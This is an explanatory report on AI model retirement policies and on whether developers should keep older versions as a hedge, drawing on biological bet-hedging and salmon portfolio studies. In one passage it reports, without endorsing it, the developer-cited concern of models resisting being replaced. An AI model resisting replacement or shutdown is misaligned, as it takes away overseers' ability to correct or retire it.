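# Should AI developers keep older model versions running as a hedge?

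## How AI models are retired and what keeping one means

Companies that develop large AI models, such as Anthropic (which makes Claude), OpenAI (ChatGPT) and Google (Gemini), release a new version every few months. Customers move to the new version, and the company usually withdraws the old one a year or two after first releasing it. The new version is normally better at most tasks, but it can have a fault that the old one lacked, and testers may not find the fault until many people depend on the model. One proposal is for developers to keep some older versions available as a hedge against faults in newer ones. Evolutionary biologists call a similar strategy in plants and animals bet-hedging, which means accepting a somewhat lower average result so that a bad year does less damage. Whether the idea carries over to AI depends on how much successive versions differ, what an old one costs to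 keep, and what "keeping" a model means.

### What a model version is

A language model is mostly a very long list of numbers, called weights, plus the software that runs them. The weights are adjusted during training and then stay fixed. A model version is one fixed set of trained weights that a developer has released or used under a distinct name. Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, for example, are different versions.

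OpenAI can change the model version behind ChatGPT while the product's name and screen stay the same. Some of the model names that programmers use can also switch to a newer version. In January 2026 Google pointed the name "gemini-flash-latest" at a preview of Gemini 3 Flash, and in May it pointed the same name at Gemini 3.5 Flash. Anyone who wants last year's behaviour back therefore needs that specific version.

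To answer a request, a computer turns the text into numbers and runs them through the model's weights, repeating the calculation for each word or piece of a word in the reply. This is fast only if the weights are already loaded into the chips' own fast memory. A hypothetical model with 500 billion weights, stored at one byte each, would take up 500 gigabytes. That is a trivial amount of data to keep on a disk, but running one copy on chips with 100 gigabytes of memory each would require at least five chips, before counting the memory needed for users' conversations. While the copy is loaded, other models cannot use the memory it occupies, whether ten people are using the old model or ten thousand.

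Capacity is the main reason developers give for retiring models. Anthropic says in *Model deprecations*, its running list of the models it serves, that it withdraws models to make room for new releases. Google also cited capacity in September 2026, when it closed its Gemini 2.5 models to new users.

### From release to retirement

Anthropic sorts its models into four stages. An active model has full support. A legacy model no longer receives updates and may be deprecated next. A deprecated model still works, but Anthropic has named a replacement and normally set a retirement date. After that date the model is retired, and requests to it fail. OpenAI has three similar stages (active, deprecated and shutdown). In this report, "deprecated" means still working, with an announced end date, and "retired" means no longer available through the developer's ordinary service.

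Not everyone uses the words this way. When GitHub (2026) "deprecated" Claude Opus 4.6 in its coding assistant Copilot on 1 September, it removed the model from most of Copilot that day. Anthropic still lists Opus 4.6 as active and will not retire it before February 2027.

AI developers give customers varying amounts of notice before retiring a model. Anthropic promises at least 60 days for publicly released models. Its five announcements in 2026 gave between 60 and 62 days, whereas Claude Opus 3 received six months in 2025. OpenAI sets the minimum by type of model. Generally available models get six months, specialised variants get three, and preview models may get only two weeks or so. OpenAI reserves the right to move faster for safety or compliance reasons. The policy is looser in practice, since OpenAI gave developers only three months' notice for GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, both general-purpose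 models, without publishing a reason alongside the date.

Google runs two services with separate retirement rules. One is Google Cloud, which rents computing to businesses. According to the late May 2026 version of Google Cloud's *model versions*, Google announces a stable model's retirement date only after the next stable version is out, and it blocks new customers from the model a month before it retires. According to the March version, Google typically set the retirement date when it released the model. A business that adopts a Gemini model on release day therefore knows less than it used to about how long the model will be available.

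Google's other service, the Gemini API, replaces models much faster. (An API, or application programming interface, lets customers' software send requests to a model.) Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash there on 13 August 2026 and replaced it eight weeks later, on 8 October. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a feed that republishes Google's own notices, lists a similar case from December. Google will withdraw Gemini 4 Argon, its most capable model when it came out in October, after nine weeks, with two weeks' notice.

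The table shows model lifetimes on each developer's own API, calculated from the developer's published dates. Where a page gives no other release date, the calculation uses the date in the model's name.

| Version | Released | Withdrawn | Lifetime | Notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 3 | March 2024 | 5 January 2026 | 22 months | 6 months |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 5 August 2025 | 5 August 2026 | 12 months | 2 months |
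| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29 September 2025 | 30 November 2026 | 14 months | 2 months |
| GPT-4o (August 2024 version) | 6 August 2024 | 14 January 2027 | 29 months | 3 months |
| o3 | 16 April 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 20 months | 6 months |
| GPT-5 | 7 August 2025 | 11 December 2026 | 16 months | 6 months |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 17 June 2025 | 1 December 2026 | 17 months | 1 month |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 13 August 2026 | 8 October 2026 | 8 weeks | same day, in the release notes |
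| Gemini 4 Argon | 13 October 2026 | 15 December 2026 | 9 weeks | 2 weeks |

So "a year or two" is a fair summary for Anthropic and OpenAI, and for Google until recently. Anthropic now says it will not retire a new model until at least a year after release. Claude Haiku 4.5 passed that minimum in October 2026 and was still active in December.

For a hedge, how a developer withdraws a model matters as well as when. Requests to a retired Claude model fail, so the customer finds out. Google now automatically reroutes requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash, which spares customers an outage. But if a firm had set up its software to use the older model as a check on the newer one, the software would keep running after the switch with the newer model checking itself, and nobody would know unless someone at the firm read the release notes.

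A model also often remains available through one channel after it has been retired from another. On 16 November, more than five weeks after the Gemini API had dropped Gemini 3.7 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash, Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* still listed both as supported. Amazon's cloud service sets its own retirement dates for Claude models. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, its *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* said that the API would continue as before.

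### Five states of an older version

Retiring a model determines who can use it through the ordinary service, but not what happens to its weights. Two people who both want to "keep" an old model may want quite different things. An older version can be in any of five states.

| State | What the developer keeps | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| In service | Weights loaded on working hardware | All customers |
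| Restricted | Weights loaded, perhaps on less hardware | Approved users or staff |
| Standby | Weights loaded, or quickly loadable, but unused | Nobody until the developer switches it on |
| Archived | Weights in storage only | Nobody until engineers set up a service again |
| Deleted | Nothing | Nobody, permanently |

Keeping a model running means keeping it in one of the first two states or, on a loose reading, on standby. Keeping the weights only requires the developer not to delete them. That is far cheaper, but an archived model is correspondingly less useful in an emergency.

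The clearest promise so far is Anthropic's, in *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025), to preserve the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists. The promise also covers models put to significant internal use from then on. Anthropic described this as a small, low-cost first step that leaves it able to bring a model back. That seems right, with two reservations. The promise does not extend beyond the life of the company, so it offers no protection if Anthropic itself fails. It also mentions only weights and written records of each model's deployment, not the software needed to run the model, and without that software the weights would be a poor fallback.

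It is less clear whether Google and OpenAI keep the weights of retired models. Google Cloud describes a retired model as "permanently deactivated", which means that customers can't use it, but Google may still have the weights. OpenAI makes no promise about weights in its deprecation policy, but it says that some developers may be able to arrange dedicated capacity, meaning hardware reserved for them, to keep using a model after its shutdown date. OpenAI would need the model's weights to offer this, so it presumably archives at least some of them.

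Paid capacity of this kind is one form of restricted access. OpenAI has offered another by letting administrators of business and university accounts switch on selected older models for a limited transition period. Google also restricted access when it limited Gemini 2.5 to people who had already used it. On 18 September 2026 it told users that the 2.5 models were not deprecated and would stay until further notice, but restricted access on those terms is a weak basis for a hedge. On 2 November, as Releasebot records, Google deprecated the larger models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and 2.5 Flash, and from 1 December it sent their traffic to newer models.

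Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 but kept it running. It was the first model to go through the company's full retirement process. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that all paying users of the Claude app can still choose it, and that developers can request API access, which Anthropic intends to grant liberally. In this report's terms, the model is somewhere between "in service" and "restricted". Anthropic chose Opus 3 because users loved its character and researchers found it unusually interesting to study. It has not committed to doing the same for other models.

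Outsiders know almost nothing about standby. The lifecycle policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have no category for it, and a model version sitting idle on a company's machines leaves no public trace.

Models with downloadable weights are only partly subject to this scheme. In July 2026 Google Cloud gave three months' notice that it would stop hosting sixteen such models, including Meta's Llama 3.3 and several from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can still run them, and no company can delete every copy. For closed models such as Claude, GPT-5 and Gemini, the developer alone decides whether to keep them running.

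### What developers already keep

AI developers run several models at once, including older ones. On 3 December 2026, Anthropic listed 18 entries that still accepted requests, 16 of them active and two deprecated. These represent at most 17 separate sets of weights, because Anthropic introduced Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 in November as the same underlying model with different safeguards. The maximum falls to 15 if the two earlier Fable and Mythos pairs work the same way. In early December, OpenAI had 14 deprecated text models that it had not yet shut down, in addition to its active ones. Google Cloud named nine Gemini models in November for just one of its payment plans.

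These collections contain few old models. Anthropic's oldest listed model is Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, so apart from the special arrangement for Opus 3, everything Anthropic serves is less than 14 months old. OpenAI serves models from as far back as the summer of 2024, but only until its shutdowns in January 2027. Developers already run many recent versions side by side, and the disagreement is about whether to keep older ones.

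Developers overlap versions mainly to give customers time to move, and no one assembled these collections as insurance. Anthropic listed four drawbacks of retiring models: the loss to users who value a particular model, the loss to research, models' resistance to being replaced, and possible harm to the models themselves. The loss to research is relevant to a hedge because comparing old models with new ones can help find faults. The other three may be good reasons to keep a model, but they are separate from the case for a hedge, and a version chosen for its charm or popularity could be poor insurance.

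Whether developers should keep older models therefore depends on which versions they would keep beyond those they already serve, in which of the five states, for how long, and against which failures. The type of failure largely determines the other three. Suppose a fault entered with a model released in November 2026 and users discovered it in January. Anthropic's customers could go back to any of more than a dozen earlier models on its list, so an extra old version would add little. Now suppose a training method adopted in the summer of 2025 had introduced a fault into every Claude model released since, and nobody noticed until today. All 18 models on Anthropic's list came out after that summer, so the versions free of the fault would be Claude Opus 3 and whatever Anthropic has in its archive.

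## Why bet-hedging can favour a lower average

Keeping an old model on working chips costs money every month, and in most months nothing goes wrong, so on average the hedge can look like a waste. Biologists faced a similar puzzle with plants that leave some of their seeds dormant even in good years. They explain it by the fact that populations grow by multiplication, so over many generations the strategy with the best average can lose to one with a lower average.

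### When growth multiplies

A population that doubles in one generation and triples in the next ends up six times as large, because growth factors multiply. *Daniel Bernoulli (1738)*, an essay by Stearns (2000) on the Swiss mathematician's theory of risk, compares two populations. The first alternates between growth factors of 2 and 3, and the second between 1 and 4. Both average 2.5, but after six generations one founder has 216 descendants in the first population and 64 in the second.

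The geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of n growth factors, differs between the two populations: it is 2.45 for the first and 2.0 for the second. A common approximation is G ≈ μ − σ²/2μ, where μ is the arithmetic average of the factors and σ² is their variance, a measure of how widely they spread around μ. So if two populations have the same average, the more variable one grows more slowly.

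The approximation works well for modest swings in growth but badly for huge ones. The extreme case is a growth factor of zero in a single year, which makes the whole product zero. A population that grows a hundredfold in each of nineteen years and then leaves no offspring in the twentieth goes extinct, even though its average growth factor is 95.

### Cohen's seeds

Cohen, in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment* (1966), applied this to annual plants, which live for a single season. Each year some of the seeds in the soil germinate and the rest stay dormant. The number of new seeds each germinating seed yields depends on the weather, while dormant seeds slowly die off. Cohen asked what fraction should germinate if the seeds have no cue to the coming year's weather.

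Suppose half of all years are good and half are bad. Each seed that germinates produces four new seeds in a good year and none in a bad one. Suppose also that 90% of dormant seeds survive each year. If a fraction g of seeds germinates, the seed population multiplies by 0.9(1 − g) + 4g in a good year and by 0.9(1 − g) in a bad one.

| Share germinating | Growth in a good year | Growth in a bad year | Average | Long-run growth per year |
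|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 20% | 1.52 | 0.72 | 1.12 | 1.05 |
| 35.5% | 2.00 | 0.58 | 1.29 | 1.08 |
| 50% | 2.45 | 0.45 | 1.45 | 1.05 |
| 70% | 3.07 | 0.27 | 1.67 | 0.91 |
| 100% | 4.00 | 0 | 2.00 | 0 |

The average keeps rising as more seeds germinate, but long-run growth peaks when about 35.5% of them do. At 70%, the population shrinks by about 9% a year despite an average of 1.67, which looks like strong growth.

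An average of 2 can go with certain extinction. If every seed germinates, one seed has an average of 1,024 descendants after ten years. But there is only one chance in 1,024 that all ten years are good and the seed has more than a million descendants. Otherwise it has none. Rees (1994) makes the same general point, that a plant without dormancy maximises its average growth but dies out the first year that reproduction fails.

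When bad years yield nothing, the best fraction is g = p − (1 − p)s/(Y − s), where p is the chance of a good year, s is the survival of dormant seeds and Y is the yield in a good year. With the numbers above, g is 0.5 − 0.45/3.1, or about 0.355. For plants with very large yields, the second term is close to zero, so the best fraction is close to the chance of a good year, a result Rees credits to Cohen.

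Two further results from this example matter for any hedge. First, if only one year in a hundred is bad, the plant should hold back just 1.3% of its seeds. It then loses almost 99% of its population in the bad year, so the best strategy for long-run growth can still include years that most people would call catastrophic. Second, dormancy doesn't help if bad years are mild. If half the years were bad but each germinating seed left one new seed in a bad year instead of none, the plant would do best by germinating every seed, both in the long run and on average. The break-even point is about half a new seed per germinating seed.

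### Hedges and other ways to cope

Dormancy is one kind of hedge, in which a single parent's offspring do different things. Biologists call this diversified bet-hedging. In conservative bet-hedging, every individual plays it safe instead. Starrfelt and Kokko (2012), in *Bet-hedging*, compare the two in a setting where wet and dry years are equally common:

| Type of plant | Dry year | Wet year | Average | Geometric mean |
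|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry-year specialist | 1 | 0.58 | 0.79 | 0.762 |
| Wet-year specialist | 0.6 | 1 | 0.80 | 0.775 |
| Generalist (conservative hedge) | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 | 0.785 |
| Mixture of specialists (diversified hedge) | 0.776 | 0.815 | 0.796 | 0.795 |

The generalist has the lowest average of the four but eventually displaces either specialist. The mixture, a plant whose seeds become dry-year specialists 44% of the time, beats the generalist. That ranking depends on the numbers used. Donaldson-Matasci, Lachmann and Bergstrom (2008) found in *Phenotypic diversity as an adaptation to environmental uncertainty* that mixtures have an advantage only within a certain range of environmental variation, and that a generalist does better when conditions are more predictable than that.

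An AI developer that gave everyone one cautious, heavily tested model would be hedging conservatively. Running an older version alongside the newest is a diversified hedge, which works only to the extent that the two versions don't fail together.

Starrfelt and Kokko also point out that, on a strict definition, a bet-hedger must accept a lower average in exchange for safety. They describe a mother who can lay two eggs in one nest or split them between two, where each nest has an even chance of flooding. Either way, she can expect one surviving offspring. Using two nests makes the result less variable without lowering the average, so it isn't strictly bet-hedging. By the same standard, a developer isn't bet-hedging if it keeps an old model running because enough customers pay for it to make the service profitable.

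Organisms have ways of dealing with change other than bet-hedging. In plasticity, an individual responds to a signal, as when a seed germinates only after heavy rain. In adaptive tracking, natural selection favours different traits at different times, so the population changes over generations. Botero (2015) models adaptive tracking alongside the other responses. Real environments are partly predictable, so Simons (2014) expects plasticity and bet-hedging to evolve together.

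### How well biologists have shown it

If Cohen was right, plants whose success varies more from year to year should hold back more of their seeds. The ecologist D. L. Venable and his colleagues at the University of Arizona tested this with long-term records of desert annuals at Tumamoc Hill. The Desert Laboratory's *Bet Hedging with Seed Banks* reports that, over 21 years, reproduction rose and fell with growing-season rainfall, and that some species were much more sensitive to it than others. In the more sensitive species, a smaller fraction of seeds germinated, as the theory predicts. But species also differ in many other ways, so something other than rainfall risk could explain part of the pattern.

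An experiment with the mould *Neurospora crassa* avoids that problem. In *Experimental evolution of bet hedging under manipulated environmental uncertainty in Neurospora crassa*, Graham, Smith and Simons (2014) exposed the mould to five regimes with different frequencies of unpredictable "bad years" and let the share of dormant spores evolve. If selection maximised the arithmetic average, dormancy should have disappeared wherever bad years made up less than half the total. Cohen's model instead predicts dormancy in proportion to the frequency of bad years. Across 12 genetic lineages and 88 separately evolving samples, the results matched Cohen's prediction, with dormancy rising where it had started too low and falling where it had started too high. This is good evidence that the principle works, at least in a laboratory where experimenters control when bad years occur.

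Evidence from the wild is weaker. Simons (2011), in *Modes of response to environmental change and the elusive empirical evidence*, reviewed more than 100 studies of possible bet-hedging traits in 16 phyla (major groups of organisms) and found that most fell into the weaker categories of evidence. According to a news report, *Bet-hedging 'key to natural selection'* (2011), 12 out of 100 papers showed the traits to be adaptive. Simons's scale has six levels, from describing a trait that might be a hedge to showing that the amount of hedging matches the predicted optimum. A study of fruit flies, *Serotoninergic Modulation of Phototactic Variability Underpins a Bet-Hedging Strategy in Drosophila melanogaster*, claims to reach only the first three levels, despite its title. It showed that flies differ in how strongly light attracts them, and that some strains vary more than others, but not that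 the variation helps a lineage survive.

Simons ran one of the stronger field tests, reported in 2009, on the germination of *Lobelia inflata*, a North American wildflower, over 70 intervals in five seasons. The best time to germinate changed so much between seasons that this variation could account for how widely the plant spreads its germination. However, *Variation in developmental rates is not linked to environmental unpredictability*, a study of annual killifishes, reports a negative result in its title.

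The mathematics is secure and the mould experiment supports it, but nobody knows how common bet-hedging is in nature. A developer can use the mathematics even if bet-hedging is rare in plants. Still, the limited field evidence suggests some caution about calling every varied collection a hedge, including the sets of models that AI companies now serve.

### Do a developer's losses multiply?

The argument for accepting a lower average depends on losses multiplying, but many losses only add up. *Short‐term insurance versus long‐term bet‐hedging strategies as adaptations to variable environments* (Haaland, Wright and colleagues, 2018) distinguishes bet-hedging from what it calls insurance, using the example of a small bird in winter. A lighter bird escapes predators more easily, but one with too little fat may starve overnight. When temperatures are less certain, extra fat is insurance that raises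 the bird's own average success, because being slightly too heavy is a smaller mistake than being slightly too light. Bet-hedging is additional caution that lowers the average within a generation and is beneficial only over many generations.

Most faults in AI models probably cause additive losses. If a new version makes more mistakes in invoices for two weeks, customers lose some working time and the developer may lose some fees, but both start the third week roughly where they were. For such faults, the developer need only multiply the chance of a fault by the loss an older version would prevent, and compare the result with the cost of keeping that version. The older version may well be worth its cost. It would then be insurance in Haaland's sense, and the developer would not need to accept a lower average.

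Losses compound when they shrink the base for later growth, for example when customers leave for good or investors refuse to fund the next model. This matters more when the loss is large relative to everything the firm has. Stearns retells an example that Daniel Bernoulli worked out in 1738. A merchant in St Petersburg expects a cargo worth 10,000 rubles, and 5 ships in every 100 sink. Insurance costs 800 rubles, though the average loss is only 500. Bernoulli calculated that the merchant should buy the insurance only if his other wealth is below about 5,043 rubles.

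The same reasoning gives a rough guide for a firm. Suppose a serious failure has a 5% chance of happening each year and a hedge would prevent the whole loss. The last column shows the most the firm could pay each year without reducing its long-run growth.

| Share of the firm's value lost | Average loss per year | Most the hedge is worth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.05% | 0.05% |
| 10% | 0.50% | 0.53% |
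| 50% | 2.5% | 3.4% |
| 90% | 4.5% | 10.9% |

For small losses, the geometric mean adds almost nothing to ordinary cost-benefit analysis. It matters much only when a single failure could wipe out about half the firm's value. One faulty version could do that to a start-up whose only product runs on it, but is unlikely to do it to Google, which has many other businesses.

AI does fit the biological model closely in one respect, since everyone who uses a model version shares its faults, much as every plant in a valley shares a drought. Risks that strike individuals separately tend to average out across a large population, so the arithmetic mean is a good guide to its growth. The geometric mean is the better guide when the whole population has its good and bad years together, as in Starrfelt and Kokko's example, where every plant gets the same wet or dry year.

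### Can the developer see it coming?

A seed has to commit before the season's weather is known, but a developer can release a model, watch what happens and switch back. This is plasticity, which is much better than hedging where it works. If the seeds in Cohen's example could forecast the weather perfectly, all of them would germinate in good years and none in bad ones, and long-run growth would be about 1.90 a year instead of 1.08.

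A year after his first paper, Cohen extended the model to organisms with some information about what is coming, in *Optimizing reproduction in a randomly varying environment when a correlation may exist*. Suppose the seeds in the example get a forecast that is right 80% of the time. All of them should stay dormant when the forecast is bad, but only about 74% should germinate when it is good. Long-run growth under this strategy is about 1.31. An imperfect forecast therefore reduces the need for a hedge but does not remove it.

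*Bet-hedging in innate and adaptive immune systems* describes hedging as favoured when the environment is hard to predict, or when responding to it is burdensome or infeasible. For an AI developer, much depends on how long a fault stays hidden. If users notice within days that a new version gives dangerous medical advice, the developer can move them to the previous one, and there was little reason to have kept part of the traffic on the old version. If the fault goes unnoticed for a year, switching back doesn't undo the harm already done. Some users would have escaped that harm if they had been on an older version without the fault.

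Switching back also requires an older version to switch to. A developer that has deleted its older versions may spot a fault immediately but can only repair the new model or shut it down. Plasticity and hedging therefore both give reasons to keep old versions, but in different states. A developer that relies on warning needs an old version on standby, or in an archive if it can wait. One that expects no warning needs the old version in use before anything goes wrong. Developers can also do something like adaptive tracking by training and releasing a corrected model, and the faster they can do that, the less useful an old version is.

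### Whose survival counts

In biology, a hedge benefits the lineage, meaning all the plants that carry the same genes, but individuals can lose by it. A seed that stays dormant in a good year and dies the next winter gains nothing. Similarly, if an AI developer diversified by keeping a tenth of its customers on an older version in case the new one was faulty, those customers would get a worse model in most years, mainly for the benefit of everyone else. They might reasonably object unless they had chosen the older version or paid less for it.

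A developer's shareholders may also want less hedging than the people who depend on the developer. Shareholders can lose no more than they invested, while being first with a better model may bring them a very large reward. When rewards accelerate in this way, more variation in outcomes can raise the average reward. *Bet-hedging across generations can affect the evolution of variance-sensitive strategies within generations* (Haaland, Wright and Ratikainen, 2019) studies how this kind of risk-taking within a lifetime interacts with the caution favoured over many generations.

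Competition works against hedging too. A hedge costs money in every calm year, while a rival without one can spend that money on growth. Libby (2019), working with William Ratcliff, modelled organisms that face frequent disasters and limited resources. When disasters came in runs, the best strategy for competing was among the worst for surviving, and populations could evolve to extinction. Stearns adds that if bad years are rare and variation is otherwise low, risk-takers can stay ahead for hundreds or thousands of generations. A company that drops its older versions could therefore outperform a more careful one for as long as anyone compares them, even if the careful one has the better long-run strategy.

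The question may be more urgent for a customer than for the developer. A hospital that has built its record-keeping around one model could suffer far more from a fault, relative to its size, than the company that sold it the model. The hospital is then like the merchant with few rubles besides his cargo, but the developer decides whether to keep the old version. Society can survive the failure of any one developer if others offer a substitute. For society, the closest equivalent to a zero is irreversible harm. An older version protects against that only if people are already using it, or switch to it, before the harm happens.

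### Seeds, archives and running models

A dormant seed is more like archived weights than an old model in service. The seed uses almost none of the water and light that growing plants compete for, and a drought that kills seedlings doesn't harm it. An old model in service is more like a hardier kind of plant that takes up space among the others. Some dormant seeds die every year, and archives also lose value over time. The weights can remain perfect copies, but the engineers who understood the model leave, and the software that ran it may not work on newer chips.

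A developer faces less of a trade-off than a plant does. A plant has only so many seeds, so each one it leaves dormant is one it can't grow that year, which is why the best strategy in Cohen's example lowers the average from 2 to 1.29. A developer can archive the old weights and still run the new model on every chip it has, so archiving barely lowers the average. By Starrfelt and Kokko's strict definition, archiving is therefore hardly bet-hedging, and a developer can justify it as a precaution without an argument about geometric means. The trade-off in Cohen's model returns when the old version occupies chips that a newer one could use. Keeping it running is then worthwhile as a hedge only if a copy from the archive would arrive too late.

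## How correlation limits the value of diversity

Running an older version of a model beside the newest one protects a developer only if the two don't fail together. Correlation, written ρ (the Greek letter rho), measures how closely two quantities move together. It is 1 when they always rise and fall in step, 0 when they have no tendency to move together, and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. Even a moderate correlation between their failures removes most of the benefit of having many versions.

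### Counting independent parts

Suppose a system has n equally variable parts, each with variance σ², and every pair of parts has correlation ρ. The variance of their total is nσ² for the parts themselves, plus ρσ² for each of the n(n − 1) ordered pairs. Averaging the parts instead of adding them divides the variance by n², which gives:

variance of the average = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ]/n

Starrfelt and Kokko use the same formula in their analysis of bet-hedging. If the parts are independent, ρ is zero and the variance is σ²/n. If they are correlated, n parts give the same variance as n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ] independent parts, which is the effective number of independent parts.

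| Actual number of parts | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.1 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 1.82 | 1.33 | 1.05 |
| 5 | 5 | 3.57 | 1.67 | 1.09 |
| 17 | 17 | 6.54 | 1.89 | 1.10 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 10 | 2 | 1.11 |

Five parts with a correlation of 0.5 count as 1.67 independent ones, and adding more parts with the same correlation can never bring the count above 2. In early December 2026 Anthropic was serving at most 17 separate sets of weights. If their results had a correlation of 0.5, the 17 would count as 1.89 independent models. The second model would add a third of an independent model, and the other fifteen together would add a little over half of one.

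A developer often cares more about whether a failure happens than about variance. If two versions each fail with probability p, and their failures have correlation ρ, the chance that both fail together is p² + ρp(1 − p). If each fails in one month out of 100 and the failures are independent, both fail together in one month out of 10,000. With a correlation of 0.5, they fail together in about one month out of 200. The second version then roughly halves the risk of having no working model, while an independent one would cut it by a factor of 100.

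### When a worse part helps

An older version is usually worse than its successor, so it matters whether adding a worse part can improve the whole. Starrfelt and Kokko answer this by splitting the variance in the usual approximation for long-run growth into two factors:

G ≈ μ − ρσ²/2μ

Here μ is an individual's average growth, σ² is how much an individual's results vary, and ρ is the correlation between individuals of the same lineage. A lineage can therefore make up for a lower average by reducing the variance, as a generalist plant does, or by reducing the correlation, which is the main effect of a mixture of specialists.

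In the example of wet and dry years, a lineage that mixes wet-year and dry-year plants outgrows a lineage of only wet-year specialists, even though the dry-year plants are the slightly worse type. Individual plants' success varies slightly more in the mixed lineage, but the correlation between plants falls from 1 to about 0.01 because some do well in wet years and others in dry years.

Now suppose the second type is another wet-year plant, with a growth factor of 0.59 in dry years and 0.99 in wet ones. Its average is 0.79, the same as the dry-year specialist's, so a lineage in which 44% of the plants are this new type has the same average as the mixture above. But its long-run growth is only 0.770, compared with 0.795 for the mixture and 0.775 for the original wet-year plants alone. The new type does slightly worse than the original in both kinds of year, so it can never make up for the original's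 losses.

A small share of a second type raises long-run growth if, and only if, the yearly ratio of its growth factor to the first type's averages more than 1. The dry-year specialist's ratios are 1.67 and 0.58, which average 1.12, so a small share of it helps. The second wet-year plant's ratios are 0.98 and 0.99, so no share of it helps.

Suppose an older AI model does 95% as well as the newest one in ordinary years, and the newest one has a serious fault in one year out of 20. Giving the older model a share of the work passes the test only if the older model does about twice as well as the newest one in the bad year. The calculation assumes that results multiply from year to year, which is realistic for most developers only for very large losses.

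One hedge can also reduce the need for another. Starrfelt and Kokko note that a plant whose seeds already spread across varied habitats gains less from other ways of hedging. Similarly, a hospital that already uses models from two developers would gain less from keeping an old version of either.

### Salmon that boom and bust at different times

Ecologists have measured the value of diversity most thoroughly in salmon. In 2010, Daniel Schindler of the University of Washington and his colleagues published the best-known study, on sockeye salmon in Bristol Bay, Alaska. They used about five decades of records, which, according to Scientific American, included the fish's numbers and ages. The bay's sockeye belong to several hundred populations, each adapted to its own part of a stream or lake. Some spawning grounds do well in wet years and others in dry ones, and fish from different places spend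 different lengths of time at sea.

Schindler's team compared the variability of the whole run with that of its component stocks, using the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean). According to the summary in *Weakened portfolio effect in a collapsed salmon population complex* (Carlson and Satterthwaite, 2011), the whole run was 41% to 77% more stable than the individual stocks. Science News' *Diversified portfolio yields benefit for salmon stocks* reports that the team calculated managers would have to close the fishery every two or three years without this diversity, compared with once every 20 or 30 years with it. The estimate for a fishery without diversity is less certain than the measured difference in stability, because no such fishery has existed.

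California's Central Valley has fared worse. Dams cut Chinook salmon off from many of their spawning grounds, and five hatcheries now breed fish to make up for the losses. In 2008 managers closed the fishery for the first time in its 157-year history. Carlson and Satterthwaite analysed 52 years of estimated returns to nine rivers and compared the first 25 years with the last 25. Among the five rivers of the Sacramento basin, the average correlation rose from 0.23 to 0.39. Pooling those rivers reduced the coefficient of variation by 46% in the early period but only 28% in the later one. By the formula above, the five rivers fell from the equivalent of about 2.6 independent rivers to about 2.0.

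The same data show that a low correlation adds little stability if one part is much smaller than the other. Rivers in the neighbouring San Joaquin basin had an average correlation of only 0.135 with those in the Sacramento basin, but the San Joaquin's combined returns were typically about a tenth as large. Adding them made the Central Valley total just 2% more stable than the Sacramento total. Including more rivers didn't always help either, as the steadiest combination within each basin left some out.

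In *Weakening portfolio effect strength in a hatchery-supplemented Chinook salmon population complex* (2015), Satterthwaite and Carlson suggest that salmon numbers in different rivers began to rise and fall together because of trucking. Hatcheries started driving many of their young fish to the estuary so that more would survive the journey to the sea, but trucked fish are worse at finding their way home. Typically 3% to 5% of salmon stray to another river, but for trucked fish the rate can be as high as 80%. Estuary releases jumped in 1981, and over the following decades the average correlation among all nine rivers climbed to nearly 0.7, from about 0.2 at the start of the records. Even rivers without hatcheries became more correlated. There was no matching rise in the nearby Klamath–Trinity basin, where hatcheries release almost all their fish on site. Satterthwaite and Carlson acknowledge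 that an observational study can't prove the cause, but the comparison makes their explanation plausible.

Moore, McClure and colleagues (2010), in *Synchronization and portfolio performance of threatened salmon*, found a similar pattern further north. Over 40 years, more than 90% of the Chinook populations in the Snake River basin became more synchronised as hatchery breeding increased, while Bristol Bay's sockeye showed no such trend. Price et al. (2021), in *Portfolio simplification*, write that hatcheries and artificial spawning channels may enlarge some populations but can also erode local diversity.

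The hatcheries were trying to save more fish, and each truckload probably helped. An AI developer could likewise make its versions more alike unintentionally, by reusing whatever data and training methods worked last time. A long period without incidents wouldn't show that the versions still differed enough for one to work when another failed.

### Insurance needs different responses

In 1999 the ecologists Shigeo Yachi and Michel Loreau proposed the insurance hypothesis, which holds that a variety of species protects an ecosystem's overall performance when conditions change. *Role of functionally dominant species in varying environmental regimes* describes the two effects involved. In the buffering effect, species respond to changes at different times or in different directions, so overall performance varies less. In the performance-enhancing effect, the species that does best under current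 conditions becomes dominant, which raises average performance.

In a hypothetical pasture with two grasses, half of all years are wet and half are dry. One grass yields 10 tonnes in a wet year and 2 in a dry one, and the other does the reverse. A field of either grass alone averages 6 tonnes a year, with large swings. A field split permanently in half yields 6 tonnes every year, so the split removes the swings without raising the average. If the better-suited grass could take over the whole field each year, the yield would be 10 tonnes every year. Real grasses take time to spread, so an actual pasture would fall somewhere in between.

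Neither effect would occur with two grasses that both did well in wet years, however different the plants looked. Ecologists call the relevant property response diversity. *Combining field experiments and predictive models* defines it as differences between species in how they respond to outside disturbances, such as grazing or changes in the water supply, and says that insurance effects require it. The species must also do the same job. In a drought, a deep-rooted grass can replace a shallow-rooted one as cattle feed, but a cactus can't, even though it would survive the drought.

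### Is it only averaging?

In 1998 Daniel Doak and colleagues argued that ecologists were reading too much into results like these. The total of any set of varying quantities, even random numbers, will vary less relative to its size than its parts typically do, unless the parts are perfectly correlated. A more diverse ecosystem will therefore tend to look more stable even if its species don't interact.

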